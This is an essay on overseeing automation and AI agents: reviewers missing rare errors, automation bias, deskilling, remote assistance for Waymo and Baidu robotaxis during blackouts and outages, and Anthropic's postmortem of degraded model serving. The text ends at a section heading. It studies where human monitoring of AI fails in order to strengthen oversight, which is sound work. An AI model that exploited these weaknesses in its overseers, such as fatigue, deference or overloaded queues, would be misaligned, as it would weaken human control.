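Monitoring an automatic controller is no easier than taking over from it. A company installs the controller because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" because, if the controller weighs more information than a person can, and does it faster, the person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

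Automation takes away the easy parts of a job, which also gave people practice for the hard parts. The better it works, the less practice people get, and Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from years of manual work, which later generations wouldn't have. The invoice company has the same problem, because its current clerks learned by paying invoices and new hires will learn by watching an agent.

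*AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's essay, applies this argument to office work done by AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues do too, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument probably applies less strongly to a clerk than to a pilot, because most invoices can wait while someone works out what is happening and an aircraft can't. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. The argument also combines several mechanisms, some better supported by evidence than others.

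### Watching for rare errors

Bainbridge claims that even a highly motivated person can keep watching for only about half an hour when little happens on a display. Her claim draws on experiments that Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. Volunteers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour.

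People also miss things because they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

To see what this could mean for the example company, suppose it has a poorer agent that gets 100 of its 10,000 daily payments wrong, and clerks check every payment before the money moves. If there are N wrong payments and the clerks catch a share d of them, then

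N × (1 − d)

get through. Clerks who catch 90% let 10 wrong payments through each day, and clerks who catch 40% let 60 through. Now suppose the company buys a better agent that makes only 50 mistakes a day, and the clerks relax, so that their catch rate falls from 90% to 40%. Then 30 wrong payments get through, three times as many as with the worse agent. To do as well as before, the clerks would have to catch 80%.

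That could happen, but Wolfe's numbers suggest it isn't the usual result. In his experiment, tools became 50 times rarer, but the share that people missed only about quadrupled. In 1,000 pictures, people would miss 35 tools when they were common and 3 when they were rare. On those figures, a better agent would still leave fewer errors overall, but the clerks would catch a smaller share of them than the company expects. The danger is that the company gives the agent riskier payments because it assumes its clerks still catch 90%.

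Bainbridge proposed leaving this kind of monitoring to automatic alarms, which raises the question of who notices when an alarm stops working. Making people keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can even hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, so Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

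### How long it takes to regain control

The most precise measurements of people taking over come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a simulator reads or uses a phone while the car drives itself. An alert then sounds, for example because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane, and the researchers measure the time until the volunteer brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of the 520 average times, measured under different conditions, was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 83 metres.

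Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they want to.

Comparisons within the same experiment give a better idea of what causes delays. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. In a handful of studies, an alert that drivers could hear or feel saved about 1.4 seconds compared with one they could only see. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they had to take over.

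These figures leave out much of the danger. They are averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer, with collisions among the outliers. The analysis also measured how soon drivers acted but not how well, and a driver who brakes after two seconds may not have noticed the lorry behind.

Giving drivers more warning before they take over helps only up to a point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, concluded that outcomes get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers can mistake a very early alert for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, though researchers still have to test how well that would work.

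Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. They warn that takeover times in real cars can differ a lot from times in simulators. But the manufacturers' figures came from test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, so part of the difference may be that they were already paying attention.

If the company holds each payment until the next morning, a clerk has time to think. But the clerk may still lack situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on. A flagged invoice for €4,000 looks ordinary to someone who doesn't know that the agent has already paid the same supplier twice that week.

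### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required the car to wait. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, the car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, without hitting anyone.

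The NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause, so the reason for the wrong answer isn't public. The worker may have lacked context, as Bainbridge's argument would predict, or may have had a poor view or misread the picture. Most of the fallback worked. The car detected a difficult situation, stopped safely and reached a person, but the person's answer ended the stop. Someone at the scene probably wouldn't have done better, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

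*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on seven self-driving car companies' replies to the senator's questions. All seven said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but the Austin car did not. The senator's staff ask whether the worker had a US driving licence, because half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local one. This worker was in Michigan, so a foreign licence seems an unlikely explanation. None of the companies would disclose how often remote staff help their cars, so outsiders can't work out how often the help is wrong.

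Waymo's software had also made this mistake on its own. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that some cars had stopped for school buses and then set off again too early. The software had wrongly determined that the cars were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and updated all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, two months before the worker in Michigan answered "No".

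In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether that update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025. Waymo counters that it has had no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The Austin case therefore doesn't prove that the car should have decided alone.

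A worker who wrongly keeps a Waymo car stopped for a school bus holds up traffic for a minute, but one who wrongly tells it to go sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Waymo could therefore let one worker keep a car stopped but require two to send it past a possible school bus. The invoice company could likewise let any clerk block a payment to a new bank account but require two to release it.

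### Agreeing with the machine

Even alert, well-informed people can defer to a machine that is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a set of mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

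An agent shows people a plan and a list of steps as well as an answer, which gives them even more to agree with. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in records of an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its work in text and screenshots.

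The participants in the first study worked with the agent on several tasks at once, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this calculation produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

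In the second study, participants checked finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive.

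The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary one. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. The published averages work out to 13 of 24 wrong answers caught with each interface. The new interface made participants more confident when they missed an error, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

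These studies are small, but the conditions favoured the reviewers. They knew their job was to judge the answers, half the answers in the last study were wrong, and they had about five minutes for each. A clerk with hundreds of payments to check, nearly all of them correct, would probably do worse. But the clerk would know the work much better than these participants knew their assigned questions.

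Approval fatigue comes from too many requests, unlike fading attention, which sets in when too little happens. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove they have stopped reading, because most of the actions may well be harmless. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence, because the human testers got worse as the session went on.

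Fixed rules could reduce both problems by approving harmless actions automatically. Reviewers would then see fewer prompts and should refuse a larger share of them, which would make their task more like that of the volunteers in Wolfe's experiment who missed only 7%. But if the rules approve too much, dangerous actions will never reach a reviewer.

### Whether skills fade

The most discussed recent evidence on skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help doctors spot polyps. After its introduction, the AI was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

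The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

The drop would be alarming if AI caused all of it, but the study can't establish that because nobody randomly assigned patients to the period before or after AI arrived. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. One possibility is workload, since busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study covered 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those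 with AI, even after leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

It also isn't clear that the doctors lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. Three months is also a short time to forget something they had done for 27 years on average. They may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out, and searched less actively when it was off. Changing a habit like that should be easier than rebuilding a lost skill.

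A longer study found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that doctors who already found many adenomas became better at working without AI, while the others stayed the same. But the research team included developers of the AI system. Since there is one study on each side and both have weaknesses, we can conclude only that loss of skill is a real possibility and that hospitals should measure it.

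In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various amounts of the automation turned off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. These results support Bainbridge on knowledge more than on manual skill, and knowledge is the part that matters to a clerk or to a programmer who reviews an agent's code.

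### When people work alongside AI

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination typically fell short of the better one when the task was to choose between options, and did better when the task was to create something. It tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

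This makes sense if people often can't tell when to overrule the machine. Suppose a clerk judges 95% of difficult invoices correctly and the agent 98%. If the clerk overrules the agent at the wrong times, the pair might get 96%, which is better than the clerk alone but worse than the agent alone. The experiments used older AI systems, and with today's stronger ones the person is more often the weaker partner. But the result is an average across experiments, so a well-designed combination might still do better than either alone.

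A Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women shows how much the design can matter. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is normal in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the system had marked.

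Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. With AI, 12% fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a difference small enough to be due to chance. There should have been more if single radiologists, knowing that the AI had given a low score, were missing cancers that two would have found.

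This is much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy studies, because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random. It is good evidence against the view that people always get worse when they work with AI. It doesn't contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, though, since the trial had no group in which AI decided alone. The trial also didn't test whether the radiologists could still do their work without the system.

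The arrangement was also very different from an agent that runs by itself until it needs help. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so nobody had to return to the work after months away. AI decided which mammograms would benefit most from a second reader. The invoice company could copy this by having one clerk check every payment and a second clerk check the riskiest tenth. But then it would need enough clerks to read 10,000 invoices a day, and it presumably bought the agent to avoid that.

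### Which remedies have evidence

Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers are doing. If the company plants 50 false invoices over a month and the clerks catch 20, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%, which is precise enough to rule out 90%. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport security avoids this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images and telling the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was fake. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. So planting errors can improve detection as well as measure it, at least when people are searching images.

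In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance, which supports rotating the staff who monitor a system. Breaks restore attention, but they won't stop a clerk from deferring to a plausible answer or bring back knowledge that has faded.

For fading skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Even one rehearsal helps, since the drivers were a second faster on their second takeover, though they had just done the first and may have expected another. The results from the Polish doctors suggest that regular unaided work may not be enough. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions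 and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly objects to treating human variability as a fault to remove, arguing that few of the usual remedies would work without people's ability to adapt.

Two studies have more directly tested having people decide before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues included this among several methods of making people think before accepting AI advice. As a group, the methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, recording a provisional answer first led to less agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method is therefore most useful when the reviewer is at least as good as the machine. It also uses up much of the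 time the AI was supposed to save.

The company could save time by applying the method to a sample. Each day the clerks might decide 50 invoices, including some difficult ones and a few with planted errors, without seeing what the agent proposed. At two minutes each, this would take 100 minutes. The clerks would get regular practice, and every disagreement with the agent would be a reason to look for the right answer. If the clerks' accuracy began to fall, the company would find out before it had to depend on them.

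## Are there enough people when many systems fail at once?

A clerk can handle only one invoice at a time. If the illustrative invoice agent hands over 200 of its 10,000 daily invoices and each takes two minutes, one clerk can process them in under seven hours. If the company that supplies the AI model has an outage, all 10,000 invoices need a person. That is 333 hours of work, or a full day for 42 clerks, and no company would pay 41 extra clerks to be on standby for an outage.

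### Why average demand misleads

Companies usually decide how many people to employ by forecasting demand. This works well when requests for help arrive independently, because random peaks are then fairly small. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, where each car needs 30 seconds of human help once an hour, an average of 25 people are busy at any moment. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation is about √25, or 5, so the number almost never goes above 45, and a team of 70 would seem more than large enough.

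A fleet of 300 cars would need about nine people, or one for every 33 cars, by the same rule of four standard deviations above the average. The larger fleet needs only one for every 67, because random peaks are smaller relative to the average when there are more cars. A growing company can therefore employ fewer people per car without anyone noticing a difference on an ordinary day. But it also has fewer people per car when a single event, such as a power cut, makes hundreds of cars need help at once.

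### How Waymo's remote assistance works

Several makers of driverless vehicles employ people to advise the vehicles remotely. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can give its driverless trucks information or advice but can't steer or brake them.

Waymo's arrangement is similar. A car that meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, sends a question to a shared pool of workers. Someone certified for that kind of question answers it and returns to the pool. The car stays in control and can reject the advice. Nobody watches a particular car, so a worker starts each case knowing only what the car sends. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A more experienced team in the US handles collisions and the police.

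In February 2026 about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. The median one-way signal time was about 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to the workers abroad. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that workers answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone replies.

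Waymo staffs the pool based on forecasts for each city and time of day. It expects to need fewer workers per mile as its software improves, which is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November. If 70 workers were still on duty, each would be responsible for about 64 cars. Seventy workers could be plenty or far too few, depending on how often the cars need help.

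### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission this timeline:

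- **Noon:** The first signals fail. For several hours the cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble.
- **About 3 pm:** Waymo starts returning some cars to their depot because its own buildings are losing power.
- **About 5 pm:** Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level and answers slow down. Some cars stand at dark junctions, adding to the congestion.
- **About 5:55 pm:** Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the work of parking the cars or calling them back.
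- **The next day:** Service resumes, except where the power is still out.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to collect it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), misreported the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

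The cars managed most junctions, but the exceptions did harm. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout had overloaded the hotline staff too, who were supposed to help when the first group of workers couldn't. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to staff a hotline that connects callers to a person within 30 seconds.

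Waymo blamed the scale of the blackout combined with its cars' caution at dark traffic signals. Its staff told a city hearing in March that they hadn't suspended service at once because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the power company's repair estimates had been too optimistic. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

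By Waymo's own timeline, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports Koopman's argument. The city's emergency director remembers problems starting almost as soon as the lights went out, which would make the delay longer. But suspending the service wouldn't have cleared the streets immediately, because cars already out still had to park or return past the same dark signals.

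Having too few workers may not have been the only problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fourth one first doesn't help, because the cars ahead still block it.

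### How long the queue gets

The invented fleet has 70 people on duty. If each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 of the cars are in a blackout, each might drive for two minutes after an answer before it reaches another dark signal and sends another request. Without a queue, those cars would send 320 requests a minute, more than twice what the workers can handle. The queue therefore grows until the cars spend so long waiting that they send only 140 a minute.

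Let N be the number of cars, X the number of answers per minute, Z the minutes a car drives between requests, and W the minutes from a request to its answer. Each car sends one request every Z + W minutes, so once the workers are fully busy

N / (Z + W) = X, or W = N/X − Z.

Here W is 800/140 − 2, or about 3.7 minutes, including the 30 seconds the worker spends on the request. Each car is stopped for 3.7 of every 5.7 minutes, so about 520 of the 800 cars are stopped at junctions at any moment.

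This assumes the workers ignore the rest of the fleet. If the other 2,200 cars still need help once per hour of driving and join the same queue, the average wait rises to about 5.5 minutes, both for cars in the blackout and for cars in cities that still have power.

The formula also allows a comparison of remedies, again leaving out the rest of the fleet:

| Illustrative arrangement | Minutes from request to answer |
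|---|---|
| 800 cars, 70 workers, 2 minutes of driving between requests | 3.7 |
| Twice as many workers | 0.9 |
| Half as many cars | 0.9 |
| 4 minutes of driving between requests | 1.7 |
| 6 minutes of driving between requests | about 0.5 |

Taking half the cars off the road helps as much as doubling the staff, and a company can probably do it sooner than it can find 70 trained people on a Saturday evening. The real blackout was milder than this example because the 829 cars weren't all there at once, and 7,000 crossings is about eight per car over the whole day.

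### Fewer questions

Waymo's remedies included reducing how often its cars send confirmation requests. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. It also has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner.

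Engineers who distrust human fallbacks can fairly cite this as evidence. The cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out, but some blocked the road because they were waiting for a person's permission.

But Waymo had added the check because a car might be wrong, and the car is no more likely to be right when the queue is long. Whether it was safe to cut back on confirmations depends on how often the workers' answers changed what the cars did. If workers told a car to wait once in 10,000 requests, dropping the confirmations makes little difference. If they did so once in 100, then for every 1,000 confirmations Waymo drops, ten cars will cross when a person would have told them to wait. The person may also be wrong, as the school bus in Austin showed. Waymo may know the figure, but it hasn't published it.

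People are still involved if a person decides when to mark a region. That person makes one decision for hundreds of cars, which uses scarce staff much better than hundreds of separate confirmations. But a mistake in that decision affects every car in the region. The remedy also applies only to blackouts, and the next event may raise a different question.

At the March hearing, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote help.

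### What seven companies told a senator

Seven companies wouldn't tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often people intervene. In February 2026 the senator had asked them how often remote sessions take place, per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions change the vehicle's plan. These are almost exactly the figures needed to resolve this dispute.

Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests means little when cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, warned that companies measure these things differently, so a comparison could mislead. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies, since one company's "request" may be a question about a dirty seat. A regulator could solve this by defining the terms. California had already defined one, a stop of two minutes or more, and the figure of 1,593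 comes from that definition. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January that Waymo had refused to disclose that number too. Waymo published it voluntarily three weeks later.

The companies were more open about delay. Typical delays for signals from the car to the worker ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. The longest delays were 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters most for Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, and less when the worker only gives advice while the car keeps monitoring the road.

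These figures measure how long a signal takes to travel. The senator had also asked for the average and longest times a car waits before a person starts to deal with its request, but Waymo gave only an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange. In the hypothetical blackout, cars wait almost four minutes, so the difference between a signal time of 150 milliseconds and one of 250 would hardly matter.

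Two of the replies describe ways to cope with a shortage of people. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available when those staff are overloaded. Aurora says that if nobody answers, its truck should do something safe, such as pulling off the motorway. Both are sensible, but neither would fully solve the problem in San Francisco, because offering fewer rides doesn't help the cars already stuck, and 500 cars can't all pull over on a few crowded streets.

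### Later stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure". A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and stopped where they were, as their safety strategy required. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

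If that explanation is right, hiring more remote staff wouldn't have helped, because the fault that stopped the cars also cut them off from those staff. Passengers had trouble getting help too. One told reporters that calls from the car's emergency button kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The cause remains uncertain, since Baidu still hadn't published its own explanation in September, as FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) noted.

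San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that China had resumed authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months. A draft national safety standard would require a car to handle the situation itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. Under such a rule, a company could still use remote staff, but its cars couldn't depend on them for safety.

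Waymo had trouble again on 4 July, when dozens of its cars got stuck in San Francisco's traffic after the fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge, and tow trucks had to take them away. A remote worker can't do much for a car with a flat battery, so in that kind of failure the people in short supply are tow truck drivers.

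In November the company acted earlier, tracking an approaching storm and reducing its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am on the 18th, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Floodwater still disabled one car and another blocked a junction, but this was a much smaller problem than December's. The company's response was close to what Koopman had recommended, although an earthquake, unlike a storm, comes without a forecast.

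### Offices that have let their staff go

An office can run short of people more gradually. A company might automate a task, keep the written manual procedure as its fallback, and over the next two years move the people who knew it to other jobs. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper on AI in British and European financial firms, that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A manual process counts as a control only if staff can still do the work without the AI and practise often enough to keep that ability.

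Shelby illustrates this with a bank that uses an AI assistant to answer customers' first questions. As long as the bank keeps a contact centre that could handle all the calls, it can survive losing the assistant. But the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut the contact centre, and nothing visibly goes wrong when the bank cuts it too far. The bank's records will still list the contact centre as the fallback. Shelby hasn't measured how many firms are in this position.

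The payments company Klarna cut back its human customer service and then partly changed course. In 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting again so customers could always reach a person. The assistant kept most of the work. Klarna was responding to lower quality, not an outage, so its experience is weak evidence about whether a company can switch to people in an emergency. It does show that rebuilding a human service may involve recruitment, which a company can't do the day its AI stops working.

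Shelby also points out that many firms rely on the same few AI suppliers. If one supplier fails, all its customers need people on the same day, so a plan to call in temporary staff may not work because the other customers have the same plan.

Offices have one advantage over robotaxis because much of their work can wait. Five clerks at the illustrative company could pay 1,200 invoices a day by hand, leaving 8,800 unpaid. If the company normally pays each invoice on its due date, all 8,800 are late on the first day. If it normally pays five days early, even a four-day outage makes no payment late. Paying early costs the company a little interest, but probably much less than the wages of 37 extra clerks.

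### Published rates and surprise drills

Most of this disagreement is about numbers that companies could collect and in some cases already have. A useful report would cover the busiest ten minutes of the year as well as typical ones, and would give the longest waits and the share of human answers that changed what the system did. An average number of interventions per mile wouldn't be enough, because planners were misled by relying on the average. Companies can safely drop many of their requests if people seldom change anything, but if people often do, dropping requests to shorten a queue means giving up a check that works.

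A surprise drill would test whether there are enough people to handle many failures at once, which those figures can't show. Waymo already trains its remote staff on recordings of real events, so it could send them simulated requests as if 800 cars had just reached dark traffic signals, and stop the drill if real cars began to wait. The drill has to be unannounced, because a company that knows the date can bring in extra people. Staff should sometimes have to work without a communication link or a building, since the blackout also cut power at Waymo's own facilities.

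The invoice company could switch off its agent one morning without warning the clerks. It would count how many invoices they paid, how many they paid incorrectly, and whether they handled the urgent ones first. If five clerks managed 400 in a day instead of the expected 1,200, the company would need to hire, arrange more practice or pay its suppliers earlier.

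## Can the cause of a model's failure be found?

Suppose a clerk at the illustrative company notices that the invoice agent is about to pay a €400 credit note and cancels the payment. The company loses no money, but it doesn't know why the agent made the mistake or how many other credit notes the agent will pay.

In ordinary software, a programmer notices the fault, reproduces it, finds the code responsible, explains how that code goes wrong, and confirms the explanation by changing the code and seeing the fault disappear. For the bug that treated 00417 and 417 as different invoice numbers, a programmer could complete all five steps in an afternoon.

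Each of these steps is harder with a model. AI companies have published accounts of several investigations in which they found a cause, but most of the causes were in the ordinary software around the model, where the old debugging methods still work reasonably well.

### Noticing a fault

People notice a crash at once. A model that has become slightly worse still answers every request, and it always made some mistakes, so engineers have to notice that its error rate has risen.

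Suppose a model normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test, and a new fault ruins 0.8% of requests. The success rate falls to about 79.4%. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, testers would need about 62,000 tasks before the fault and 62,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the same tasks both times would reduce the number needed, but most test sets are far smaller than 62,000 tasks.

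The 0.8% comes from a real case, described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending that share of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. Users began complaining of worse answers early that month, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A user who had reached a wrong server once tended to reach it again, so some people repeatedly got worse answers while others saw nothing unusual.

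By then there were two more faults. A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other fault affected how the servers choose each token (a word or piece of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 engineers had found that the servers sometimes dropped the most likely token, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens.

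That last bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August. Its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the root causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began. Its usual tests, including benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers users had reported.

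All three faults were in the servers and their software. The model's weights hadn't changed, although to a user it looked exactly as if the model had got worse.

### Making it happen again

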